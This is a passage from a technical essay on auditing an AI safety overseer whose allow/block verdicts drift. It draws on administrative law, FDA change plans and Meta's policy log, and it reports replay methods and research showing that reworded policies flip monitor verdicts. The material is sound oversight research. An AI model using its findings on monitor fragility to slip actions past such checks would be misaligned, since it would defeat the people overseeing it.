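US administrative law has the most developed test of whether an organisation has explained a change in its standards. Federal agencies apply general policies to individual cases, much as an overseer does, and people who lose a case often complain that the agency changed its policy without saying so. Courts handle these complaints under the change-in-position doctrine. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing position and gave good reasons for the new policy.

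Much of this comes from *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, at first did not punish broadcasters for a passing swear word used non-literally. It later decided that even a single use could break the law. The Supreme Court upheld the change, partly because the FCC had openly acknowledged it. An agency needs good reasons for its new policy and must believe the policy is better, but it does not have to convince a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones. The Court accepted a deliberate change as sufficient evidence that the agency believes the new policy is better.

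*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) concerned an agency that had abandoned a decades-old practice. The Supreme Court said that an agency explaining a change must take account of people who have relied heavily on the old policy.

The same test gives a reasonable standard for the "reason" field. The operator has to acknowledge that something changed, which it does not do by writing "clarified". It does not have to prove that the new rule is better, which would often be impossible before anyone has used it. The record should also mention anyone who depends on the old verdicts, such as a team whose nightly deployment needs an action that the overseer has always allowed. Whether the stated reason was the real one is a separate question, and courts normally avoid investigating it, as the Court noted in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

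### When the earlier rule was vague

The 2025 case arose because the earlier policy was unclear. Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new tobacco products, which have included e-cigarettes since 2016. The FDA published guidance on the evidence it would want, then rejected applications for more than a million flavoured products in 2021. Two companies sued, and a federal appeals court decided that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside.

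One dispute was over whether the FDA had changed its position on scientific studies. In 2018 the FDA told companies that it required "no specific studies". It later rejected the two companies' applications, which contained neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed the same people over time. The U.S. Supreme Court found no change of position, because the FDA had never set a clear test. The FDA had said that other evidence might be enough if it was rigorous, and had warned that reviews of existing research were weaker support. The Court accepted that companies may have expected a lower standard, but their expectation, based on noncommittal guidance, did not amount to a policy that the FDA could abandon.

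The Court reasoned similarly about comparisons between products. The FDA's guidance had given companies some choice of what to compare their products with, but the agency then rejected applications that did not show a benefit over tobacco-flavoured products. The Court called this a "predictable outgrowth" of guidance that had stressed both comparisons and the appeal of sweet flavours to young people. It noted that the companies had attempted such comparisons in their applications.

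The companies also complained that the FDA had named flavoured cartridges as its main enforcement target and then rejected their bottled liquids too. The FDA had never promised to leave other products alone, whereas the FCC had exempted passing swear words before it changed its policy.

The FDA had been firmer about marketing plans, the measures a company would take to keep its products from minors. It had called them critical, then decided not to read them "for the sake of efficiency". The FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the finding that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because it had rejected other companies with very similar plans, and the Court told the appeals court to reconsider that argument. An overseer could likewise stop considering something its rules describe as essential without changing any verdict.

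Suppose the invented operator's old rule had been "Block risky web requests". Reading a documentation page might or might not count as risky, so either verdict fits the rule. By the Court's reasoning, an overseer that starts allowing the request has not departed from any firm position in the written rule.

However, the snapshot gives the auditor a history of decisions to compare a new verdict with. The e-cigarette companies had no such history, because the rejections were part of the FDA's first major use of its new powers. If the snapshot blocks the documentation page every time, the overseer had a settled practice, however vague the text was. The Court has treated abandoning a settled practice as a change of policy, as in *Encino*, so a shift away from that practice still needs a record. If the snapshot's verdicts on the page vary, there was no settled practice to change.

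When a rule is vague, the auditor can conclude that the overseer now applies it differently and that nobody recorded a decision to do so, but not that the overseer now breaks it. The operator can prevent this by choosing one reading, logging the choice as a rule change and predicting its effects. The operator might argue instead that the new verdict followed predictably from the old text, but this is hard to believe if nobody predicted it.

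Some operators will want to keep a rule loose so that the overseer can use judgment. In a separate opinion agreeing with the Court's result, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the FDA had reasonably given companies flexibility, and she rejected the suggestion that it had been unable or unwilling to be clear. Operators who keep rules loose should expect more unexplained verdict shifts than they would see under strict rules.

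### Change plans for medical AI

The FDA has its own system for documenting changes in advance. A company that makes a medical device generally needs a new FDA review before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it often. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a set of future changes together with the device, and the company can then make them without another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

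- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the specific reason for it.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps this structure. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an FDA-approved plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

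Much of this would suit an AI overseer. The FDA recommends comparing a changed device with both the original and the most recent version, and an auditor should do the same with snapshots of the overseer. If a change fails its test, the company should record the failure and not release the change, though it can repeat the test if the failure was unrelated to the plan. An operator could likewise record a badly wrong prediction and hold back the new rule until it understands why the prediction was wrong.

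The FDA also wants companies to keep test data separate from the data they use to develop the software. An overseer's equivalent would be hiding some of the frozen cases from the people who write its rules. Otherwise they may write a rule that works only on those cases. A colleague can make the predictions for the hidden cases.

Assessing combined effects would be useful even for two rules as simple as A and B. Neither rule alone stops a reviewer from seeing what an agent has read, but the two together might, because they let the agent read a web page, save it to a file and delete the file.

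A plan should also specify whether a change applies to every device or varies between sites, and what local conditions justify the variation. This matters for overseers like the one in Claude Code, where users can add their own exceptions, so the record of each exception should state whose overseer it affects.

The FDA asks for less than the strict rule in one respect. Its pass marks apply to measures of performance, so a retrained device could meet them even if its results had changed for many patients. A list of predicted verdict changes would reveal those changes.

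### Meta's policy log

Content moderation has a simpler kind of record. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes changes to its content rules in an online Transparency Center. Meta's *Policies* explains that the company counts this as notice to users. The change log for its hate speech policy lists 25 dated versions from May 2018 to February 2024, eight of them from 2020 (Meta, 2024). The log marks additions in green and deletions in red, as screenshots in The Independent, a British news outlet, show.

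A reader can find out when the text of a Meta policy changed and how. Each policy opens with a rationale, but it gives the aims of the whole policy and does not explain why Meta changed a particular line. Comparing two versions also does not show which posts moderators should now judge differently.

The coloured text can even suggest a change where there was none. In a screenshot of Meta's January 2025 policy rewrite, one phrase appeared as a deletion but had moved to another bullet point. Moving a phrase presumably makes little difference to a human moderator, but this is less certain for an AI overseer, since Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped some of their models' verdicts. An operator should therefore log editorial changes too, with a prediction that no verdict will change.

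*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneide, 2025) reports that the rewrite also changed the explanation of the policy's purpose, removing a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and every reference to offline violence. An overseer that reads such an explanation together with the rules might become more lenient once it is gone. Schneide wrote for Open Terms Archive, which keeps its own record of changes to companies' terms, so outsiders do not have to rely entirely on Meta's log.

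The log's main weakness as a model is that it covers the public rules instead of the ones moderators use. Meta's moderators work from much more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret, and The Independent describes the public version as only a summary. Someone who compared old and new moderation decisions with the public log might find many changes with no apparent explanation, even if Meta had documented every one internally. An operator should log the exact text that its overseer reads.

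### How much detail is worth the cost

If a full record takes half a working day to complete and an operator changes its rules twice a week, the records will take about 50 working days a year. That seems reasonable for an overseer that judges a million actions a month. Delay can be a bigger problem than the work, for example when attackers have found a gap in the rules and the operator needs to close it immediately. The operator could then log the new text, the time, the approver, a one-line reason and the kind of action the rule is meant to block, and release the rule with an expiry date a week away. The rule would lapse unless someone completed the record before then.

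Heavy paperwork also encourages people to avoid it. They may save up several small changes and log them as one, which makes it harder to match verdicts to rules. Or they may describe a change so broadly that they won't have to write another record for months.

A broad record can appear to explain shifts that have nothing to do with it. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 frozen cases involve web access, and the 84 verdict shifts are spread at random across all 1,000. About 25 of the shifts would involve web access by chance, and the record "clarified web access policy" would seem to explain all of those shifts. Only about three of the 84 would be among the 38 cases listed in the full record for Rule A, and fewer still would have moved in the predicted direction.

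The FDA has tried to prevent the same problem in its change plans. The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes draft guidance in which the agency tells companies to list only "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", rather than every change they might make.

Records that are too broad do more harm to an audit than records that take too long, because people will complain about a delay, but nobody will investigate real drift that a broad record makes look like an authorised change. An operator who needs to save time can shorten the reason and the evidence to a sentence each, but should keep the old and new text, the exclusions and the predictions, because the auditor needs them to judge individual cases. Before approving a record, the operator can count how many frozen cases its description covers. If it covers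 300 and the author expects only 38 verdicts to change, the author should either explain why the other 262 will stay the same or narrow the description.

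## Tracing a verdict change to a specific rule

A documented rule change can cover a case without having caused its verdict to change. In the invented example, Rule A's record covers the public documentation page, but the operator also replaced the model, and the new model might have allowed that page under the old rules. To find out, the auditor has to run replays. In each replay, the overseer judges the frozen cases again with one component, such as a rule or the model, restored to its earlier version, and the auditor checks whether the old verdict returns.

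### Four versions of the overseer

The operator changed both the model and the rules, so there are four combinations. The snapshot has the old model and rules, and the current overseer has the new model and rules. The auditor builds the two mixed versions by pairing the old model with the new rules and the new model with the old rules. The auditor runs each mixed version three times on the 84 shifted cases and takes the majority verdict, as before. The snapshot and the current overseer have already been run three times on these cases, so the replay takes 504 extra calls.

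An overseer that can only allow or block must return either the old verdict or the new one, so every case fits one of four patterns.

| Old model, new rules | New model, old rules | What is enough to produce the new verdict | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New verdict | Old verdict | The rules alone | 45 |
| Old verdict | New verdict | The model alone | 21 |
| New verdict | New verdict | Either one alone | 10 |
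| Old verdict | Old verdict | Only both together | 8 |

The next table shows the replay for the five cases from the start of the example and one new one.

| Frozen case | Old model, old rules | Old model, new rules | New model, old rules | New model, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a public documentation page | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Agent deletes a temporary file it wrote earlier in the session | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
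| Agent submits a form on a public web page | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Agent reads the project's own public home page | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Agent deletes a log file that existed before the session | Block | Block | Block | Allow |
| Agent installs a package that the project already lists | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |

The new model blocks the package under either set of rules, so no rule change explains that shift, though it may still be legitimate for other reasons.

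The verdict change on the log file is harder to trace to a single cause. The old model applied Rule B correctly and kept blocking the deletion. The new model also blocked it without Rule B, but allowed it once the rule was added because it applied the rule too broadly. Undoing either change would restore the block, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible. The operator can still fix the problem by rewriting Rule B to name files that existed before the session.

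The web form has the same pattern as the documentation page, so the new rules caused both shifts. But Rule A's record excludes forms, so the form's shift is still presumptive drift even though the auditor has traced it to a documented rule change.

### Dividing the joint cases

Managers will probably want to know how much of the change came from the rules and how much from the model. The answer depends on which the auditor swaps first. If the auditor starts from the snapshot and changes the rules first, 55 verdicts change (the 45 and the 10), and the new model accounts for the other 29. If the auditor changes the model first, the model accounts for 31 verdicts and the rules for 53.

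The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, removes this dependence on order. It takes each contributor's effect in every possible order and averages them. With two contributors there are only two orders:

- Rules: (55 + 53) / 2 = 54
- Model: (31 + 29) / 2 = 30

This is the same as splitting the 18 joint cases equally. The rules are credited with their own 45 cases plus half of the 10 and half of the 8, and the model is credited with its own 21 plus the other halves.

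These figures are useful for summaries, such as comparing one revision with the next, but they don't measure how many shifts are legitimate. The 54 attributed to the rules includes the web form, which the operator never meant to allow, and half of the log file deletion, although a deletion can't be partly authorised. The auditor still has to check each verdict against the records.

For the 10 cases that either change alone would have produced, dates matter more than Shapley values, which are the same whichever change came first. Suppose Rule A was approved a week before it went into service on 11 May, and the new model followed in June. The project's home page then became readable on 11 May because of Rule A. If the new model had instead gone into service in April, the verdict would have shifted before there was any record of Rule A's approval.

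### Changes that cancel out

Some effects don't show up as verdict shifts. Suppose an agent tries to delete a large folder that it created in the same session. The snapshot blocks this. Rule B permits it, and the old model with the new rules allows it, but the new model is stricter about large deletions and blocks it. The snapshot and the current overseer agree, so the case is among the 916 that the comparison skips.

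If the operator later replaces the model again, this time with a less cautious one, the overseer will start allowing the deletion even though nobody has changed the rules since the last audit. An auditor who looks only at that replacement will blame the newest model, although Rule B had permitted the deletion all along.

To find cancelled effects, the auditor must run the mixed versions on all 1,000 cases, not only the 84. Running each version once takes 2,000 calls, and the auditor can then repeat only the cases where a mixed version disagrees with the snapshot.

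### What has to stay the same

A replay shows the effect of a swap only if nothing else differs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this one condition for the related task of estimating from logged agent sessions what a new safety gate would have done. An undeclared change to a tool or a hosted model breaks the condition. They also count how a server runs the model as part of the set-up, because how it batches requests can change the output.

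The other condition is that knowledge of the change did not affect behavior in the recorded session. An agent that knows about a new gate may act differently before the gate does anything. Frozen cases from before the rule change meet this condition, because the agents in them could not have known about Rule A. Newer cases may not, because agents that know they can read public pages will probably make more such requests and perhaps word them differently.

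Another reason to keep a judge's raw responses is that the code that reads them can make a verdict change impossible to trace. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of AI judges debate which of two answers was better. For one pair, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for answer A when it could not read a judge's first response, and it did not save the responses, so Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

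They also replaced the judge while keeping the answers fixed, and concluded that accuracy alone cannot show why a result changed. Successive versions of the MiniMax model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, and none of nine comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a significant difference. But the test compares the number of verdicts that became right with the number that became wrong, so it can miss shifts that balance out. The four-way replay avoids this by comparing individual cases.

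*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* gives an example of the opposite swap, in which the judge's instructions changed and the answers did not. ChatGPT scored eight saved answers from Gemini under three versions of the instructions. Under the first, all eight failed the format check and the average score was 0 out of 10. Under the next two, none failed, and the averages were 8 and 10. Eight answers are very few, but if someone had replaced the judge's model at the same time, an auditor could easily have attributed the higher scores to the new model.

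### Reverting one rule at a time

The four-way replay changes all the rules together. To find out which rule produced each of the 45 shifts, the auditor restores the old text of Rule A in the current overseer without changing Rule B or the model. The auditor then does the same for Rule B. The new model with both old rules has already returned the old verdict on all 45 cases.

| What the auditor reverts | Old verdicts that return |
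|---|---|
| Rule A alone | 30 |
| Rule B alone | 9 |
| Only both together | 6 |

In the last six cases, either rule alone is enough to produce the new verdict. For example, an agent might replace a page it downloaded earlier with a fresh copy. The overseer could allow this as reading a public page or as deleting a file the agent had created, so it could still allow the action if one of the rules were removed. An auditor who reversed only one rule change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither rule mattered.

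Conversely, a verdict change may depend on two rule changes together. For example, the overseer may allow a command that downloads a page and then deletes the file only because both rules changed, so reverting either one restores the block. None of the 45 cases in the invented example are like this. Such a case would count under both rules, and the numbers in the table would add up to more than 45.

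Real policies have more kinds of interaction. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke down the public content rules of platforms such as Meta, YouTube and TikTok into 93 small rules and labelled 92 relations between them. They distinguish four types, and each would probably look different in a replay:

- An exception can override another rule. Reverting the exception brings the other rule back into force, but reverting the other rule may change nothing in cases that the exception already covered.
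- One rule may apply only if another is met, such as a ban on violent images that holds only when someone posts them to celebrate the violence. Reverting either one can undo the effect.
- A rule can move another rule's threshold, for example by giving some content a warning label instead of removing it. Reverting it should mainly affect borderline cases.
- Independent rules don't affect each other, so the auditor can usually revert them separately.

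Two changed rules give four combinations to try, but ten give 1,024. Reverting each of the ten alone and then each pair takes 55 replays, which would find most simple interactions but miss any that involve three rules. Whoever writes a new rule can reduce this work by listing in the record which existing rules it affects.

An operator should be careful about leaving that list to a model. When Lu and colleagues asked ten models to identify how rules relate to one another, the best scored 64.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. Some models built for safety work scored below 7.

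A rule's position in the list can also affect the verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave several small models the same rules in different orders. On average, the verdict stayed the same 66% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom rules, lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy when the order changed. Some of this could be run-to-run noise, which they did not subtract. To be safe, the auditor should put the old text where the new text was. Removing a completely new rule moves every rule after it, so it helps if operators add new rules at the end.

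### Predicted changes that did not occur

A rule can also fail to have its intended effect. According to Rule A's record, 38 frozen cases would move from block to allow. Suppose 28 did and ten are still blocked. The strict rule doesn't apply to these ten, but agents still can't read pages that the operator decided they could read.

Running the old model with the new rules helps explain why. Suppose the old model allows six of the ten. Rule A works as its author expected on those six, but the new model cancels the effect. If both models block the other four, the rule failed there for some reason other than the change of model.

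Li and colleagues give some idea of how often models ignore a change of this kind. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although it was trained to apply custom rules. In the remaining cases, the models still called the conversation unsafe even though no rule on the list forbade it. They may have relied on a general sense of what is harmful instead of the listed rules.

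These models are small, and a larger one would probably follow the list more closely. Still, an operator who repeals a block rule can't assume that the overseer will stop enforcing it. Operators can easily run the deletion test on any overseer before relying on single-rule reversal.

### When rewording changes the verdict

The replay described so far depends on the assumption that when a new rule changes a verdict, it is because of what the rule means. Weng and colleagues tested this by changing a written safety policy in several ways while keeping the records of agents' actions the same.

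The first test changed the policy's meaning. A strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions" and instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. A lenient version covered the same six kinds of harm but used phrases such as "should avoid" and instructed the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Moving from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Across five models, 515 of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", which shows that the policy affected the judges' verdicts.

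The researchers then had a model reword a standard policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging the sentences, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people compared each rewording with the original on six points, including how strong the obligation was, what it covered and which exceptions applied. A rewording passed only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. The first time, 97% passed, and the researchers replaced the rest until every rewording passed.

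The last test added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number, a review date and an evaluator's ID. The table subtracts run-to-run noise from the flips in the three rewording columns, but not in the others.

| Judge | Strict to lenient | Sentences rearranged | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Irrelevant notes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
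| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | – | 6.3% |

Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewording, which they found for DeepSeek when they moved the exceptions. But their results also include a larger effect, 10.4%, for Gemini when they rearranged sentences.

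In one such flip, DeepSeek judged an agent that had found a public-health article and republished it in a blog post, which the human labels counted as safe. DeepSeek rated the action safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again when the policy's sentences were in the passive voice. When the policy was reworded with synonyms, or listed its exceptions first, DeepSeek rated the same action unsafe on the grounds that the agent had no permission to use copyrighted material.

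The effect of the irrelevant notes is less certain. Flip rates ranged from 2.5% to 10.5%, but DeepSeek's 5.0% is no higher than its noise rate, and more than half of GPT-5.4 mini's 10.5% could be noise. Still, across the four models tested, 35 verdicts moved from safe to unsafe and only eight moved the other way, so the notes seem to have made the judges a little stricter. An operator can easily avoid this by keeping version numbers, dates and approvers' names in the log and out of the text that the overseer reads.

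Weng and colleagues found that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one had a 32% effect on Claude Haiku, while three meaningless rewordings had an average effect of 3.6%. For a change that large, these figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to a real change in the policy. But most edits to an overseer's rules are much smaller. Rule A's author expected it to change 38 of 1,000 verdicts, or 3.8%, which is about what rewording alone did to Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues also weakened a rule by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". This had no measurable effect above noise on DeepSeek, while moving the exceptions flipped 9.1% of its verdicts.

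GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model they tested, did better. It responded to the lenient policy as expected, and rewording flipped no more of its verdicts than running it again did. The researchers still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips came from equivalent rewordings of cases with clear human labels, which seems harsh. Three of their five types of rewording kept the meaning, and about two thirds of the labelled cases in a sample of this size were clear, so roughly 40% of the flips would fall into this group by chance. Many of these flips are probably run-to-run noise, which is a fault in a judge but has little to do with the wording.

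An operator has to test its own overseer on its own rules, even after one good result with one frontier model. When Weng and colleagues repeated their work with a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least to the most affected by rewording among the four smaller judges.

### A control for wording

An edit can therefore cause a verdict shift that its content does not justify. This may have happened with the web form in the invented example. Nothing in Rule A permits submitting a form, yet even the old model allowed it once the new text was in place. The four-way replay and the single-rule reversal both point to Rule A, but neither shows whether its meaning or its wording was responsible.

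As a control, the operator should replay the case with an equivalent rewording of the old rule, which was "Block web requests unless the user has named the site." Rule A begins with a permission and ends with a block, so the rewording should too: "Allow requests to sites the user has named. Block other web requests." A colleague who did not write the rule should confirm that the two texts mean the same thing when read with the operator's other rules. If the overseer now allows the form, the change in wording was enough to change the verdict, and the operator should look for a phrasing that does not have this effect.

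The auditor can also reword the new rule. If the overseer allows the documentation page under Rule A but blocks it under an equivalent version, the new verdict depends on the exact phrasing. It is still the verdict the operator wanted, and the record still covers it, but the next editorial change could reverse it. The evidence that the rule's content caused the shift is strongest when the old and new verdicts each hold across several rewordings of their respective rules. With three rewordings of each rule and three runs per rewording, testing all 45 shifts takes 810 calls.

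### Asking the overseer which rule it applied

Having the overseer name the rule behind each verdict would be much quicker, and several recent systems do something like this. Li and colleagues trained a model to write verdicts such as "unsafe, policy 3", partly so that an auditor can see which rule the model relied on. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately existing models can name the rules that a conversation breaks. Its policies have about 20 rules each, roughly as many as the default block list in Claude Code's auto mode.

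GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% for policies whose rules interacted. Some of these policies had exceptions that excused a violation, and others had conditions that made otherwise acceptable behaviour a violation, such as a requirement for written consent once location data was involved. When the policies used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The measure is strict because missing one rule out of several counts as a failure, and newer models may do better. Even so, an auditor who relied on such answers would often start with the wrong list of rules.

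Even when an overseer correctly names a rule that fits the case, that rule may not have caused the verdict. The overseer might decide that a request looks dangerous and then find a rule to match. To check this, the auditor can remove the cited rule and run the case again. If the verdict stays the same, the overseer did not need that rule, though another rule may have been enough to produce it.

Quoted policy text has the same limitation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models judge posts from the social network Bluesky and quote the parts of its policy that supported each verdict. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. An uncited rule can still affect how a model reads a post, and some of the rules may not have been relevant to these posts.

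The same study includes a better test of cause, because it also varied how much of the policy the models received when judging the posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of randomly chosen posts that the models flagged. But the test added 78 rules at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

The table compares these methods with the replays.

| Method | What it measures | Does it test the cause? |
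|---|---|---|
| Four-way replay | Whether the verdict depends on the model, the rules or both | Yes, for the rules as a whole |
| Single-rule reversal | Whether the verdict depends on one rule | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| Equivalent rewording | Whether the verdict depends on phrasing | Yes, for the phrasing |
| Naming the rule by number (Li and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Whether the model identifies the right rules | No |
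| Quoting the policy (Majumdar and colleagues) | Which passages the model offers in support | No |
| Structured rules (Lu and colleagues) | Whether the model understands how rules interact | No |

Citations can still save the auditor work by suggesting which rule to revert first. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the same rules when they agreed about a Bluesky post. Their citations differed much more when they disagreed, and the differences were often informative. On posts that Gemma 4 called rude and Qwen 3.5 called safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited an exception to it. If a snapshot and a current overseer disagreed like this, the auditor would try removing the exception first.

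## Legitimate verdict changes that no rule change explains

In the invented example, 21 of the 84 verdict shifts came from the new model alone, so neither Rule A nor Rule B can explain them. They are presumptive drift, but some may be harmless or even welcome. The verdict may have changed while the standard stayed the same, or people with authority over the standard may have changed it without writing a rule. The table lists five ways this can happen and the evidence an auditor should ask for.

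| Kind of shift | What changed | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected misreading | The overseer now gets the case, or the plain words of the rule, right | Reviewers who don't know the verdicts work out the facts, and the old verdict doesn't fit them |
| Newly known facts | What the overseer knows about the world | A dated outside source, and a snapshot that changes its verdict when given the fact |
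| Better understanding of the same rule | How well verdicts follow the facts that matter under the rule | Pairs of cases that differ only in such a fact |
| Retraining on human feedback | What people's decisions have taught the model | Dated decisions on similar cases by people with the authority to make them |
| Criterion discovered while judging | The standard itself | A dated decision, with a reason, by someone with authority over the standard |

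### Errors by the old overseer

A corrected misreading is the easiest of these changes to establish. Suppose the snapshot blocked an agent from emailing a report because it misclassified the recipient as an outsider, although the session record lists the address as an employee's. The new model reads the record correctly and allows the email under the same rule against sending internal data outside the company.

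Newly known facts are harder to test for, because the frozen case may not include them. An agent might download a script from a site that attackers had taken over. The snapshot allowed this, but the new model blocks it, perhaps because its training data included reports of the attack. To test that explanation, the auditor can add a published warning about the site to the case and run the snapshot again. If the snapshot now blocks the download, missing information was enough to account for the old verdict. This may not work often. When Zhang and Yang gave old and new judges the same facts about each research proposal, the gap between the judges' scores hardly closed.

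In the invented example, the auditor gives the 21 cases to two reviewers who don't work on the overseer. The reviewers see neither verdict, because someone who knows the new verdict may look for facts that support it. They work out what happened in each case, check any outside sites or services, and apply the written rules.

| Result of the fact-check | Shifts |
|---|---|
| The snapshot misread the session record | 6 |
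| The snapshot lacked a fact about an outside site or service | 3 |
| Still presumptive drift | 12 |

In nine cases, the new verdict corrects an error, which leaves 12. One involves the package the project already lists. The reviewers found no warning about it and no rule against installing it, so nothing justifies the new block.

The auditor must also count the cases where the facts support the snapshot's verdict. An overseer chooses between only two verdicts, so a model that changed some of them at random would correct a few errors by luck and introduce others. Nine corrections show that nine shifts were harmless, but not that the new model is more accurate overall.

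### Better understanding of the same rule

A newer model sometimes changes a verdict because it understands the rules better, but agreement among models is weak evidence of this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a panel of AI judges applies a scoring guide, and a model then rewrites the clauses they disagree about. The clearer wording made the judges agree more with one another but not with people. If three other models share the new overseer's verdict, all four may be making the same mistake.

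Practice doesn't guarantee better understanding in people either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators of chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but they didn't necessarily become more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge an answer's credibility by how many sources it cited.

A judge's verdict may also depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite being checked by hand. Still, a verdict that stays the same when the criterion is reversed is little evidence that the judge understood it.

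Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a more direct test. They edit an item in two ways. Some edits change only the surface, such as the length or the order of clauses, and the verdict should stay the same. Others change something that matters under the criterion, and the verdict should change. They write the two results as probabilities:

- *S* is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't matter.
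- *R* is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that does.

An auditor needs both numbers because a judge can get a perfect score on either one while ignoring the criterion. A judge that blocks everything has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. An edit might change "in this basin" to "in all basins", and human annotators decided which edits mattered. When set so that *S* was at least 0.90, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were also better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more confident.

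An operator could run this test on both versions of an overseer, using pairs of cases that differ in one deciding fact, such as whether a recipient works for the company. If *R* rises and *S* doesn't fall, that is good evidence that the new version understands that rule better. The test works only if people agree on which facts matter, because otherwise the rule may have no settled meaning for the new version to understand better.

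### Retraining on human feedback

People can change an overseer's standard without editing its rules, by correcting its verdicts and retraining it on the corrections. The feedback then takes the place of a rule-change record, and the auditor needs to know who gave it, when, and on which cases. Approvals from users who only wanted to get on with their work don't show that the operator chose a more lenient standard.

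Even careful feedback can improve a judge on some tests and make it worse on others. In *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026), a judge learns from batches of human-verified verdicts. A score computed from the model's internal activity estimates which of its verdicts are unreliable, and training puts more weight on correcting those. The larger of two judges improved on all four public tests. On one, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer followed its instructions, accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative. But Xu and colleagues also report worse results on the safety part of another benchmark.

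An auditor therefore can't attribute every shift after retraining to the feedback. A shift is well supported if the training data include similar cases that people decided the same way, and the verdict first changed in the version trained on them. Without such cases, the shift may be an unwanted side effect. To detect side effects, Xu and colleagues tested a judge for a private auditing task on 2,634 earlier cases as well as 894 later ones. Auditors can use the frozen cases to test an overseer in the same way.

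The invented operator got its new model from a provider and did not retrain it on its own feedback, so this kind of shift can't account for any of the 12.

### When the judgment comes before the rule

The most serious objection to the documentation requirement comes from research on how people grade language model output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks.

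The nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade some outputs to find out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, a term that doesn't imply anything unauthorised. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two started with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another hadn't considered whether it was acceptable for the model to turn the hashtag #Nike into "Nike" until some outputs did so. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades.

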